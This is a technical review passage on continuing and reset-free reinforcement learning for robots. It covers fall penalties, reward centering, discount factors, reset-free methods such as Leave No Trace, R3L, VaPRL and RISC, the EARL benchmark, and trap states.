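Resets can rescue an agent from a bad state. In the standing-up task, DDPG's humanoid spent long periods with its torso at nearly the same low height and angle. It was physically able to leave that position, but it explored too weakly to find a way out. A random reset moved it out without any skill on its part. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of rescue as one reason to exclude resets from tests of agents meant to learn throughout their lives.

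Resets also limit the range of states the agent has to learn about. Swimmer's observations include the angle of its front link, which has no upper or lower limit. Without resets, the swimmer trained with TD3 gradually turned until this angle reached −50 radians, about eight full turns, in the first million steps. Eight full turns leave the swimmer in the same physical position, but the network receives an angle it has not received before.

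Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu tested this explanation by converting every angle to the equivalent value between −π and π, which leaves the physics unchanged. Without resets, this change raised the margin over a random policy by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC, all statistically significant. The gains for TD3 and SAC were about three quarters as large as those from random resets, and the gain for DDPG was more than four times as large. On this task, the resets mostly made up for a poor choice of inputs, which an engineer can fix on a real robot without resets.

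A sparser reward can make the first problem much worse. Farrahi and Mahmood built a continuing version of Reacher in which the agent gets a reward of 100 when its fingertip reaches the target at low speed, and zero otherwise. The target moves only after the fingertip reaches it this way. When the arm returned to its starting position every 50 steps, their continuing version of SAC learned the task. Without those resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned far more slowly, because the arm often sat still or stayed pressed against a joint limit. SAC had mostly succeeded without resets in the other study, where the reward still signaled which way to move when the arm was far from its target.

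The usual distance reward would not work here because the target moves after each success. An agent that reached the target would immediately be far from the next one and lose reward, so it would do better to stay close to one target without reaching it. The docking spacecraft learned to hover in the same way, though here no episode ends. The incentive to hover comes from what follows success, whether that is termination or a new target.

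### The price of a fall

Five other tasks, which reward a robot for moving forward quickly, had no time limit but still reset the robot if it fell or flipped over. Each reset subtracted 10 from the reward, and the robot then continued from its starting position. The researchers also trained the same algorithms on episodic versions, where the agent maximises only the rewards before the next reset. They then ran both sets of policies in the continuing tasks for 10,000 steps.

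The policies from continuing training had the higher average reward rate in 16 of the 20 comparisons. In 10 of those 16, the lead was more than twice its standard error, a measure of how much the lead could vary by chance. The policies from episodic training had an equally clear lead in only two comparisons, both on a two-legged walker.

SAC's results on Humanoid, a simulated human figure, show how the extra reward can come at the expense of stability.

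| SAC on Humanoid | Continuing training | Episodic training |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 8.01 | 6.16 |
| Resets in 10,000 steps | 163.5 | 1.4 |

The continuing policy fell about once every 61 steps and the episodic one about once every 7,000. Policies from all four algorithms fell clearly more often on Humanoid after continuing training. On the other robots, the number of falls varied so much between runs that only PPO's increases on Hopper and the two-legged walker are well beyond chance.

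The reason for the extra falls is that they cost so little. Suppose a fast gait earns a per step, falls once every L steps and loses K for each fall. Its reward rate is about

a − K/L

Suppose a gait earns a reward of a per step before penalties and falls every L steps, with a penalty of K per fall. A steadier gait that earns c per step and never falls is better only if K is greater than (a − c)L. Before penalties, the continuing SAC policy earns about 8.2 per step and the episodic one about 6.2. The continuing policy falls every 61 steps, so K would have to be about 120 for the episodic policy to do better, but K was 10.

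In the episodic version, a fall ends all future rewards. At γ = 0.99, a robot receiving a reward of 6 per step would lose about 600 in discounted reward. Termination therefore penalizes falling heavily without the designer having to set a penalty. In the continuing version, the agent loses only the explicit penalty and the reward it misses while regaining speed. Switching from episodic to continuing training can therefore greatly reduce the total penalty for failure without the designer intending it.

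Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu tested this by training some policies with a reset cost of 1 and others with a reset cost of 100. The reward rates below exclude the reset cost, so they measure only how well the humanoid moved.

| Humanoid | Reward rate, cost 1 | Reward rate, cost 100 | Resets, cost 1 | Resets, cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 7.76 | 7.47 | 337.8 | 75.6 |
| TD3 | 6.21 | 7.78 | 274.6 | 5.5 |
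| SAC | 7.64 | 7.61 | 215.3 | 2.2 |
| PPO | 7.66 | 6.28 | 201.7 | 111.8 |

With the higher penalty for falling, SAC's humanoid almost stopped falling and kept nearly the same reward, so it had not needed to fall to move fast. With a penalty of 1, its 215 falls lowered its average reward by only about 0.02 per step, far too little to notice among the random variations of training. TD3 got more reward with the higher penalty. PPO lost a good deal of reward, and its humanoid still fell more than once every hundred steps.

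Raising the reset cost doesn't always help. On the four-legged robot, a higher reset cost reduced DDPG's reward rate from 7.13 to 4.60 and SAC's from 7.61 to 6.67, with no clear change in how often the robot flipped over. PPO did much better with the higher reset cost, as flips fell from 204.9 to 5.5 and the reward rate rose from 2.34 to 4.08. The researchers conclude that the reset cost is partly a description of the task and partly a setting to tune, like a learning rate. With Hisaki and Ono's method, the designer specifies how often resets may happen instead of choosing a reset cost directly, but still has to decide how many failures are acceptable.

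Continuing training can match episodic training on episodic return if falls are penalized heavily enough. Farrahi and Mahmood changed the rewards of three more robots as they had changed Hopper's, but with smaller fall penalties of 100 for the two-legged walker and 50 for the four-legged robot and the humanoid. On all four robots, continuing SAC collected about as much of the original reward between resets as episodic SAC did.

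For a robot that has to hold something, the time a real reset takes gives a reasonable minimum penalty for dropping it. A simulator can put a dropped cup back in the hand on the next step, so the robot loses almost no reward. If a person in the laboratory would need 30 seconds to pick the cup up, a robot that acts 20 times a second and earns 1 per step of holding would lose 600. A penalty of 600 in the simulator would match that loss, but it would need to be larger to account for breakages.

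### Letting the agent decide when to reset

A designer can let a robot request a reset instead of resetting it whenever it falls. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu give the example of a cleaning robot that gets trapped by cables and asks to be put back on its charging dock. In principle, such an agent could collect more reward by recovering from some falls and requesting help only when it can't recover. But it has to learn which situations it can't recover from, and that requires spending time in them.

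The researchers tested this on the same five robots by removing the automatic resets and adding one more number to the agent's action, the probability of a reset on that step. This made exploration difficult, because a policy that chose the number at random would reset on half of all steps and never get far from its starting position. They therefore used much lower reset probabilities when collecting the initial random data. DDPG and TD3, which explore by adding random noise to their actions, needed less noise on the reset probability than on the other numbers. SAC receives a bonus for varied actions, and with its usual setting it still reset very often at the end of training.

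In many cases, the final reward rate was similar to the rate with automatic resets, and PPO did better on the four-legged robot and on a running robot called HalfCheetah. The clearest failure was on Humanoid, where all four algorithms did considerably worse and DDPG reset on almost a third of its steps. DDPG's reward rate there was 4.10, below the roughly 4.6 that a random policy earns with automatic resets.

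Part of the difficulty may be a shortage of training, since some algorithms were still improving after 3 million steps. Automatic resets also make learning easier by signaling when a situation is hopeless and sparing the agent from having to learn anything about lying on the floor. Without them, a robot that should notice when it has lost its grip for good would need to learn this for itself or have a separate detector.

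### Discount factors, shifted rewards and centering

Long holding tasks often call for a discount factor close to 1, but standard algorithms tend to perform worse with such a high value. On Humanoid with automatic resets, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 cut the margin over a random policy by 42% to 75%, depending on the algorithm. Adding 100 to every reward hurt performance even more on most tasks, although it doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task.

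Reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the reward rate from every reward, prevented much of this harm. The table compares each version of SAC with its own performance at γ = 0.99 and unshifted rewards. A loss of more than 100% means the policy did worse than a random one.

| SAC | γ = 0.999, ordinary | γ = 0.999, centred | Rewards + 100, ordinary | Rewards + 100, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
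| Reacher, no resets | −0.2% | −0.1% | −120% | +0.1% |
| Four-legged robot, no resets | −41% | −41% | +9% | −10% |
| Hopper, reset after falls | −8% | +4% | −21% | +0.4% |
| Humanoid, reset after falls | −68% | −9% | −114% | −3% |

The Reacher result suggests that adding a constant to a reward for staying at a target would ruin a policy that ordinary SAC otherwise learns well. A designer might add one to make all the rewards positive, expecting no effect in a task that never ends. Centering the rewards almost eliminates the problem.

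The choice of discount factor still matters for centred algorithms. Naik and colleagues found that their centred method gained more as γ approached 1, but on these larger tasks, centred algorithms could still do much worse with a higher γ, as with the four-legged robot. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu suggest that this may be because none of the algorithms had really solved the hardest tasks without resets, even at γ = 0.99. With automatic resets, centred algorithms usually worked well even at γ = 1, where ordinary value estimates can grow without limit.

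Centering also helped at ordinary settings. In separate runs of 1 million steps, the researchers compared the average reward over all of training with and without centering. But the published averages are misleading because one task accounts for so much of the improvement.

| Algorithm | Mean gain over 15 tasks | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 10% |
| TD3 | 22% | 11% |
| SAC | 158% | 3% |
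| PPO | 9% | 4% |

SAC gained 2,273% on Swimmer, where it had learned very little without centering. Its mean gain on the other 14 tasks was about 7%. On Reacher, centering changed the result by less than 1% for every algorithm.

The comparison also slightly favours centering. On the tasks where the agent did not control resets, the researchers tried two discount factors without centering and 15 combinations of discount factor and step size with it, then reported the best result from each set. The best of 15 noisy averages tends to be higher than the best of two. That could explain some of the small gains, but not the large ones on Humanoid with automatic resets, where DDPG and TD3 roughly doubled their margins.

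A robot learning in one unbroken run also could not try many settings. *Position* (2024) argues that designers of such agents should tune them with limited access to the environment and then deploy them without further tuning. By that standard, centering is attractive mainly because it makes a poor choice of γ or a shifted reward less harmful.

Of the several ways to estimate the number to subtract, the method based on the temporal-difference error improved results most consistently. A simple running average of rewards also worked well for DDPG, TD3 and SAC, even though theory predicts bias when an algorithm learns from old data. A third method, which uses the average value of a fixed set of states and actions, helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Rojas and Lee later improved the temporal-difference method on the Atari game Pong with a modified update, although the usual update was also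 stable there.

### Methods without a discount factor

The Meta researchers tested only discounted algorithms, so their results don't cover methods that optimise the average reward directly. Hisaki and Ono compared their average-reward version of SAC with ordinary SAC at several discount factors and with ARO-DDPG, an average-reward version of DDPG. They report only competitive performance, but this is still useful because their method needs no search for a good γ. ARO-DDPG was also one of the three earlier methods that Adamczyk and colleagues outperformed.

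Avoiding a search over discount factors could matter on Swimmer. Adamczyk and colleagues averaged 30 runs of ordinary SAC at each of several discount factors. SAC failed at the default of 0.99 and could solve the task after careful tuning, but small changes in γ still had a large effect. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu also found a large effect on Swimmer without resets. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 made the margins of TD3 and SAC about eight times as large, although the same setting severely hurts performance on Humanoid.

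Neither group's main comparison includes ordinary SAC with reward centering, which would be the natural baseline. Centering changes only a few lines of a familiar algorithm, so a designer would want to know whether removing the discount factor altogether improves on it. The tests are also mostly of locomotion, where the robot should keep moving and has no particular place to stop.

### Which tests measure holding?

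Most of the evidence on deep algorithms in continuing tasks comes from robots that run, hop or swim. The number of falls is some evidence of how well a policy maintains a goal, in this case staying upright. But the reward is mainly for speed, and a policy can score well while falling every few seconds. A few tasks in these studies are closer to the problem of reaching a goal and staying there.

| Task | What earns reward | What it measures |
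|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid, Swimmer and similar | Moving forward | Locomotion |
| Reacher with a target that jumps every 50 steps | Being close to the target on each step | Reaching and brief holding together |
| Reacher with a target that moves after success | Each slow arrival | Repeated reaching |
| Humanoid standing up | Mainly the height of the torso | Getting up and staying up |
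| Pendulum | Each step with the pole nearly upright | Holding |
| Ball on a screen | Each step with the ball above a line | Holding, with a real arm |

Reacher's reward rate can't distinguish reaching the target slowly from holding position there poorly. Suppose the target jumps 20 cm away. One arm approaches steadily for 20 steps and then stays on the target for 30. Another arrives in half the time but hovers 2.5 cm away for the remaining 40 steps. Their average distance from the target is about the same, so their scores are too. An evaluator could tell them apart by scoring only the last ten steps before each jump. In the standing-up task, most runs without resets failed before holding became an issue.

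The pendulum and ball tasks come from Farrahi and Mahmood. In the ball task, a UR5 arm points at a screen, and a ring appears where it is pointing. A simulated ball falls under gravity, and the arm has to drag it upwards with the ring. The reward is 1 for each step the ball is above a line and −10 for each step it is below, so the arm has to keep the ball above the line about 91% of the time to average zero reward. If the arm drops the ball, the task continues, and the arm has to lift the ball again.

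Two changes to SAC were tested to cope with the lack of resets. One rescales the signals inside the critic, on the suspicion that very uneven value estimates were making the arm commit to the same few actions. The other checks the average reward every 100 steps and encourages more random actions whenever it has not improved. Each change restored the performance lost on the simulated Reacher. On the real arm, rescaling led to emergency stops on every attempt, and combining the two changes also failed. Only SAC with the second change alone learned to keep the ball up without resets, and that result comes from a single run.

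The result was different on the pendulum, where the agent received a reward of 1 for each step with the pole within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright, and falling did not trigger a reset. Continuing SAC learned this task without either change, but adding the rule for more random actions alone made it fail. One possible reason is that the average reward stops improving once the pole stays upright and earns 1 on every step. The rule would then make the actions more random, just as it does when an arm is stuck against its joint limit.

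## What happens when a robot must learn without being reset?

When an agent fails at the pendulum or ball task, the pole or ball falls, and the agent can practise again. But a closed door stays closed unless someone opens it, so a robot that has closed it once can keep collecting the reward for a closed door without closing it again.

In reset-free training, the environment is reset very rarely or never. An agent trained this way may stay at the goal and never learn to reach it from anywhere else. To practise, it has to leave the goal on purpose and give up the reward for being there. When episodes instead end on arrival, the agent may learn to reach the goal without learning to stay there.

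### Agents that hold on to a lucky success

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one agent without resets on a simulated game of ball in cup, where the agent has to swing a ball on a string up into a cup. Once it had caught the ball, it earned the maximum reward by keeping it in the cup. When a test began with the ball hanging below the cup, the agent could not catch it.

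Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern with a simulated three-fingered hand that had to move an object to a target position and angle. Soft actor-critic needed about 200,000 steps with resets, and 500,000 without, to bring the object's average distance from the target below a set threshold during training. The hand seemed to have learned the task in both cases. But when the object started elsewhere in tests, the policy trained without resets left it far from the target. Zhu and colleagues say this is probably because the agent spent its training "stuck at the goal" and collected little data from other states.

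These agents would do well at a job that only required keeping the ball in the cup, but they would fail if something knocked it out, because they would have to reach the goal again from an unfamiliar state.

Random exploration will eventually open a closed door if the agent keeps trying every action, but this can take a very long time. An agent that is reset every 200 steps gets 1,000 attempts in 200,000 steps, while an agent that is never reset may get only one. Most reset-free methods therefore give the agent a second objective that moves it away from the goal state.

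### Doing the task and undoing it

Eysenbach and colleagues train two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return everything to a starting state.

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's critic estimates how well the reset policy could get back to a starting state after that action. If the estimate is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and gives the reset policy control. This is an early abort.
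3. Otherwise the forward policy acts and learns from the task reward. It keeps control until its turn, a fixed number of steps, runs out.
4. The reset policy takes its own turn. Its reward is high in states that resemble the starting ones, such as standing upright for a walking robot.
5. If none of the last N turns of the reset policy ended in an acceptable starting state, the program asks for a reset from outside.

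If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, its critic estimates the probability that a reset will succeed. In a small grid with some inescapable squares, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut outside resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. In a simulated pushing task, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary episodic training with half as many outside resets. For a running robot that could fall off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many outside resets as ordinary training and ended with a higher reward.

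On ball in cup, the agent with two policies learned to catch the ball, because the reset policy kept dropping it again.

Early aborts also affect which goals the agent pursues. Another grid had two equally good goals, one of which the agent could never leave after reaching it. The reset policy kept the forward policy away from that one. This is sensible if permanent states are dangerous, but some tasks are meant to end in a permanent state. If a robot had to glue two parts together or snap a latch shut, its reset policy would block the last step. The method assumes that the reset policy can get back from at least one of the best-rewarded states.

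### Seeking unfamiliar states

If a reset policy always returns to the same place, the task policy comes to depend on starting there. Zhu and colleagues argue that the agent should instead practise from as many different states as possible. In their system, R3L, the second policy is a "perturbation controller" trained only to reach states the agent has rarely visited. The two policies alternate for equal numbers of steps, so the task policy must start from wherever the perturbation controller left the object.

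One network learns to predict the output of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. Its prediction error is low in familiar states and high in unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as a reward for novelty.

R3L was tested on a real three-fingered hand, which learned from camera images and example pictures of the finished task, without anyone resetting it. The hand learned to slide beads along an abacus wire in 5 hours and to turn a valve in 17. It succeeded from nearly all starting positions, while the same system without the perturbation controller failed from most of them. For the valve, a trial counted as a success if the final angle was within 15° of the goal, which is stricter than counting success at any step. But valves and beads generally stay where they are when the fingers let go, so after reaching the goal the hand only had to avoid disturbing them.

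### Starting closer to the goal

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduced VaPRL, which chooses where each attempt should start. Early in training, the agent starts close to the goal, where success is easy. As it improves, its starting points move back towards the standard ones.

For a task goal g, the next starting point C(g) is the solution of

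minimise (distance from s to the standard starting states), subject to V(s, g) ≥ ε

where V(s, g) is the estimated value of trying to reach g from state s, and ε is a fixed threshold. Suppose the value is simply the probability of success, and the point mass can reach x = 0 from rest at −1, −2 and −3 in 90%, 70% and 40% of attempts. With ε at 0.5, the next attempt starts at −2. Once the mass succeeds from −3 half the time, attempts start there, and so on back to −6.

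The agent has to travel to each starting point itself. A single network, which receives the current goal as an input, steers the agent first toward the starting point C(g) and then toward the goal g. The program changes the goal when the agent reaches it or a time limit expires.

In simulation, VaPRL needed 500 times fewer resets than episodic training to learn to close a door, and 1,000 times fewer to move a mug around a table or lift an object with a robot hand. Each task took fewer than 20 resets. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues limited the method to environments where the agent can always undo what it has done.

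### Six tasks with very rare resets

Researchers had tested these methods on different tasks, which made them hard to compare. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, December 2021) introduced EARL, a benchmark of six simulated tasks.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Steps between resets | Steps in a test trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Move a mug to one of four places | 200,000 | 200 |
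| Door | Close a door | 200,000 | 300 |
| Peg | Insert a peg | 100,000 | 200 |
| Kitchen | Operate several fittings, such as a microwave and a burner | 100,000 | 400 |
| Light bulb | Pick up a bulb with a four-fingered hand and move it to a set place | 400,000 | 400 |
| Minitaur | Walk a four-legged robot to points in a pen | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Episodic training usually resets the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps. The intervals between resets in EARL represent a person stepping in every few hours or days. In the first three tasks, the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the agent gets a few demonstrations of doing and undoing the task. The other three tasks have dense rewards and no demonstrations.

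EARL scores every algorithm in two ways. Deployed evaluation asks how good a policy the algorithm has produced. Let J(π) be the return that policy π collects in fresh trials from the standard starting states, π\* the best possible policy, and πₜ the algorithm's best guess after t steps of training. The score is the total shortfall

D = [J(π\*) − J(π₀)] + [J(π\*) − J(π₁)] + [J(π\*) − J(π₂)] + …

and lower is better. An algorithm therefore scores well by finding a good policy quickly. In practice, the researchers ran ten trials every 10,000 steps, and the agent did not learn from them.

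Continuing evaluation has no separate trials. It is the reward rate over the agent's whole training life:

C = lim (1/h) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_h], as h → ∞

Continuing evaluation counts the reward for every action the agent takes, including exploration and any time it spends undoing the task. It suits a robot that learns while it works, such as a cleaning robot whose owner cares how clean the floor is every day, whereas deployed evaluation suits a robot that finishes training before it starts work.

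### Reset-free training on EARL in 2021

All the methods used soft actor-critic, with five training runs per task. The table gives the average deployed score of the final policy. The maximum score on each of the first three tasks is 1.

| Method | Tabletop | Door | Peg | Kitchen | Light bulb | Minitaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −2,705 | −239 | −1,041 |
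| Forward and reset policies | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −2,733 | −242 | −986 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 | −2,639 | 729 | −186 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – | – | – |
| Frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,204 | 2,029 | −42 |

No reset-free method solved peg insertion. VaPRL scored 0.02, equivalent to one success in 50 trials, while training with frequent resets gave a perfect score. The kitchen results were no better. On the tabletop task, however, all three specialised methods beat training with frequent resets.

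Deployed scores measure successful trials, not time at the goal. A robot needs some steps to close an open door, so no policy could score exactly 1.00 if the score were the share of steps with the door closed. A policy that closed the door and leaned on it would score the same as one that closed it and moved away.

In the first three tasks, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and 0 for every other step, so the continuing score is the fraction of its lifetime spent at the goal.

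| Method | Tabletop | Door | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 1.2% | 37.3% | Under 0.1% |
| Forward and reset policies | 0.5% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| R3L | 0.1% | 36.9% | Under 0.1% |
| VaPRL | 0.9% | 57.4% | Under 0.1% |

The two evaluations gave very different results on the door task. Under plain reinforcement learning, the door was closed for more than a third of the agent's life, yet the final policy never closed it when the test started with the door open.

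Plain reinforcement learning had the best continuing score on two of the six tasks, tabletop and kitchen. Sharma, Xu and colleagues call this unsurprising, because plain reinforcement learning rewards an agent for staying at the goal, whereas the other methods make it explore. This incentive exists, but it explains little of the tabletop result, because the agent spent 98.8% of its time away from the goal and so had not learned to stay there. Plain reinforcement learning's lead over VaPRL on that task, 0.3 percentage points, was also smaller than the standard error of its own score. All the methods tested on the kitchen task did badly.

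Continuing evaluation comes closer than deployed evaluation to testing whether a robot can stay at its goal, because a robot that loses its goal stops earning reward. But it also penalises practice, since an agent whose forward and reset policies take turns of equal length can spend at most about half its life at the goal, however well it stays there. The average also doesn't distinguish one long stay from many short ones. A share of 37.3% over 200,000 steps could be a single stay of 74,600 steps or 746 visits of 100 steps each. Even the single long stay would be little evidence of control if the task were closing a door, because a closed door stays closed without the robot's help.

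### Longer gaps between resets

To see why plain reinforcement learning did so badly, Sharma, Xu and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on two simpler simulated animals, a cheetah that had to run forward and a fish that had to swim to a target. They varied the gap between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps, and both animals did much worse with longer gaps.

In principle, the cheetah doesn't need resets, since it can keep running across an endless plane. The researchers blame bootstrapping. With few resets, each value estimate depends on the next in a chain of up to 200,000 steps, so errors can spread much further. They broke the chain by applying the termination mask on every thousandth step.

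Treating every thousandth step as terminal almost completely restored the cheetah's performance. This is the same mistake as treating a time limit as an ending, which usually makes learning worse, but the error here is small. If those steps are spread roughly evenly across states, then at γ = 0.99 the average effect on the targets is about the same as lowering γ to 0.989.

The fish did not benefit, and its performance still fell as the gaps grew. After reaching its target, the fish has to swim away before it can practise reaching the target again, and a better value update does not make it leave. Occasional random resets, which helped in several of the continuing tasks described earlier, would give the fish new attempts, but reset-free training is meant to avoid resets.

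Even agents that leave the goal on purpose can end up practising in the wrong places. When robots were trained with forward and reset policies, the tabletop gripper drifted into the corners, the peg got stuck around the box it was meant to enter, and the four-legged robot wandered far from its targets. Frequent resets had kept agents near the starting states and the goal, where practice was most useful.

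### Policies that can start from anywhere

Practising from unusual positions can also make a policy less sensitive to where it starts. Sharma, Xu and colleagues started the final tabletop policies from positions spread evenly over the whole table. Performance fell by 37.4% for the policy trained with frequent resets, by 14.3% with forward and reset policies, and by 2% with VaPRL.

This matters for holding a goal, because a robot that loses the goal has to recover from wherever it ends up. A policy that works from anywhere on the table should be better at putting back a mug that somebody has moved. Nobody moved the mug after the robot had placed it, so the test did not check this. The test also covered only one of the six tasks.

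The benefit probably comes from the variety of starting states, not from the absence of resets. In a separate tabletop experiment, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues had the simulator place the agent directly at the starting points that VaPRL would have chosen. The agent learned better than it did with resets to the standard start or to random states. A designer working in simulation can therefore keep the resets and vary the starting states. On a real robot, where each reset takes somebody's time, reset-free training provides some of that variety without extra effort.

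### Learning when to change direction

The methods tested in 2021 alternated between doing the task and undoing it, switching after a fixed time or when the agent reached its current goal. *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RISC, a method that has the agent switch early if it is already confident of success, so that it would spend less time in places it has mastered.

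An extra critic estimates the agent's competence, defined as

F = γᵏ

where k is the number of steps the current policy needs to reach its current goal. With γ = 0.99, F is 0.90 at ten steps from the goal and 0.37 at a hundred. The probability of switching on a given step is

P = F · (1 − βᵗ)

where t is the number of steps since the last switch and β is a constant between 0 and 1. The second factor starts near zero and rises towards 1, which prevents an immediate switch back. Without it, even a competence of 0.1 would make the agent turn round every ten steps on average, and it could shuttle back and forth in one small area. RISC also sets a minimum length for each turn.

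Patil and colleagues also bootstrap the value update at a switch, as Pardo and colleagues do at time limits. If they used a termination mask instead, the forward policy's targets would depend on where and when the reset policy handed over control, and would keep shifting as that policy learned. In their tests, removing the bootstrapping hurt performance considerably, and removing early switching hurt it modestly.

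This does not contradict the cheetah result, where masking some steps helped, because the cheetah's masked steps were rare and did not depend on where it was. Switches between policies happen much more often and tend to come at or near the goal, so masking those steps would remove the value of the states the agent is trying to reach.

Patil and colleagues reported results for RISC on four of the six EARL tasks, all but the kitchen and the light bulb. On door and peg, RISC matched or beat training with frequent resets, whereas in 2021 every reset-free method had failed at peg insertion. Patil and colleagues consider the door and tabletop tasks close to solved. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of the environment and trained on the tabletop task with only one reset, at the start.

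### What the agent practises after it arrives

These methods differ in whether the forward policy practises staying at the goal. In Leave No Trace and R3L, the forward policy runs for a fixed number of steps. If it reaches the goal early, it can keep earning reward there until the steps run out, as in a fixed-length episode. VaPRL and RISC change the goal on arrival, so the agent immediately tries to leave. For the forward policy, this is much like an episode that ends at success.

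VaPRL partly makes up for this by reusing its data. It stores each step several times, labelled with different goals, and recalculates the reward for each. The critic can therefore learn from steps away from the task goal that leaving loses reward, though the agent still collects few examples of staying. RISC bootstraps at the switch, but that helps only if the network's estimate of the goal state's value is accurate. Early switching may worsen the problem, because the agent often turns round before completing the final approach, where it would have to slow down.

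A short stay at the goal would take little time away from practising how to reach it. Suppose an arm takes 50 steps to reach its goal and 50 to go back. In 200,000 steps, it can make 2,000 attempts. If it stayed at the goal for 20 steps each time, it could still make about 1,667 attempts and would also get more than 33,000 steps of practice at holding. The conflict between holding and practising is severe only if the agent tries to hold the goal indefinitely. None of these papers tests how long the forward policy should stay before it switches.

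### States with no way back

Reset-free methods rely on the agent being able to undo its mistakes, but many mistakes are permanent. *MILES* (2024) describes several reinforcement-learning agents that trained on simulated tasks without resets. In two of the tasks, fitting an object onto a square peg and putting in a light bulb, the agent dropped the object it was holding when its gripper moved randomly during exploration, and never grasped it again in the training time available. In another, the agent knocked a cup off the table and learned nothing useful afterwards.

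Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured this problem directly. If an agent has a probability ε of entering an inescapable state on each step, the probability that it is still free after t steps is

(1 − ε)ᵗ

An agent with a one in 10,000 risk of failure at each step survives a 200-step episode 98% of the time, but its chance of surviving 200,000 steps without a reset is about one in 500 million. It can improve those long-run odds only if its risk falls fast enough as it learns.

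Shaik and Venkataraman's benchmark lets researchers vary how easily an agent gets trapped without changing the best route to the goal. In one task, a robot arm had to push a cube to a target near the edge of a table. As the target moved closer to the edge, the share of reset-free trials that ended with the cube permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. With episodic training, it stayed at zero. Shaik and Venkataraman then added a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach. The cube left the table just as often, but the arm could always recover it, so the earlier trials had failed because the arm couldn't retrieve the cube, not because pushing it was difficult.

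In a navigation task with a trap near the route, agents trained with Leave No Trace, R3L and RISC all became trapped more often as the trap grew. With a small trap, 63% of trials ended in capture until a safety program was added that predicted when the agent could no longer get back, which prevented every capture. The program did not help the arm with the cube. It predicted the falls accurately, but the arm could not reach round the sliding cube to stop it.

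An agent that gets trapped stays trapped, so the benchmark checks for this at the end of each trial. It does not check whether an agent that avoids the trap stays at its goal.

### Large pretrained policies

Most of this work trained small networks from scratch. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train vision-language-action models that had already learned from many demonstrations. The models had to put objects on receptacles in four simulated scenes, with a new instruction every 80 steps. The researchers varied how often the simulator reset the scene.

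| Steps between resets | OpenVLA: success | SpatialVLA: success |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65% | 65% |
| 320 | 37% | 25% |
| 2,560 | 0% | 2% |

One cause was the arm's starting position. The demonstrations generally began from one fixed pose, but without resets each task began with the arm wherever the last one had left it. Moving only the arm back to its usual pose, which a robot can do without human help, raised SpatialVLA's success by 25 percentage points at the middle interval and 10 at the longest. Wang and colleagues also found that a familiar pose restores a policy's performance on its next task.

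The other cause was that objects gradually spread beyond the arm's reach. With the arm correction and 2,560 steps between scheduled resets, SpatialVLA succeeded 14% of the time. When the simulator also reset any scene with an object on the floor or out of reach, success rose to 64%. Training the policy to tidy the scene did not help, because tidying was as hard to learn as the original tasks. A policy trained to disturb the scene, as in R3L, kept the model from learning any task.

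Fewer resets again produced more adaptable policies. Wu and colleagues trained models with resets every 80 or every 320 steps, then tested them on four tasks in a row, starting with objects crowded together. Success meant completing a task within 80 steps. On the first task, success rates were about the same for both intervals. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time with the longer interval and 26% with the shorter one, and SpatialVLA 33% and 18%. On the fourth, the longer interval gave OpenVLA roughly twice the success rate of the shorter one, and SpatialVLA roughly three times. They did not measure whether objects stayed in place while the robot worked on the next task, although the set-up would make that easy to record.

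### Learning on real robots

A real robot cannot restart its surroundings as a simulator can, so recent projects have tried to automate the resetting that a person would otherwise do. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) turns real-world practice into an agentic system, in which vision-language models help run the practice loop without resets. It contrasts this with earlier systems that relied on a learned undo policy, a set of tasks that happen to reset each other, or an explicit curriculum. It also describes Robot-Trains-Robot, a recent system in which a second robot teaches a humanoid by resetting it, supporting it for safety, giving it rewards and setting its training schedule.

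Automatic resets of this kind reduce human work, but they give the learner no reason to stay at a goal. If the teacher resets the humanoid on success, the learner's experience ends there, as it would in a simulator. Farrahi and Mahmood's ball task, which had a single successful run, is still the most direct test of staying at a goal on a real arm without resets.

The October 2026 review by Meinert and colleagues sets a stricter standard for lifelong learning. The agent should keep learning through one uninterrupted life, with no resets that erase the consequences of its actions and no outside signal of when one task ends and another begins. Leave No Trace meets this standard only partly, because it still divides experience into repeated attempts with separate forward and reset objectives.

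Those conditions are the first of ten properties in the review, which also include memory, planning and limits on computing resources. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which one agent has all ten. The ten do not include keeping a goal condition true. The closest example of this that they discuss is LiSP, which plans with learned skills and tries to avoid states it could not recover from. In its tests, a simulated hopping robot and a four-legged one had to match, without resets, a target speed that changed on a schedule. Holding each speed until the next change is a maintenance goal, though one that requires the robot to keep moving.
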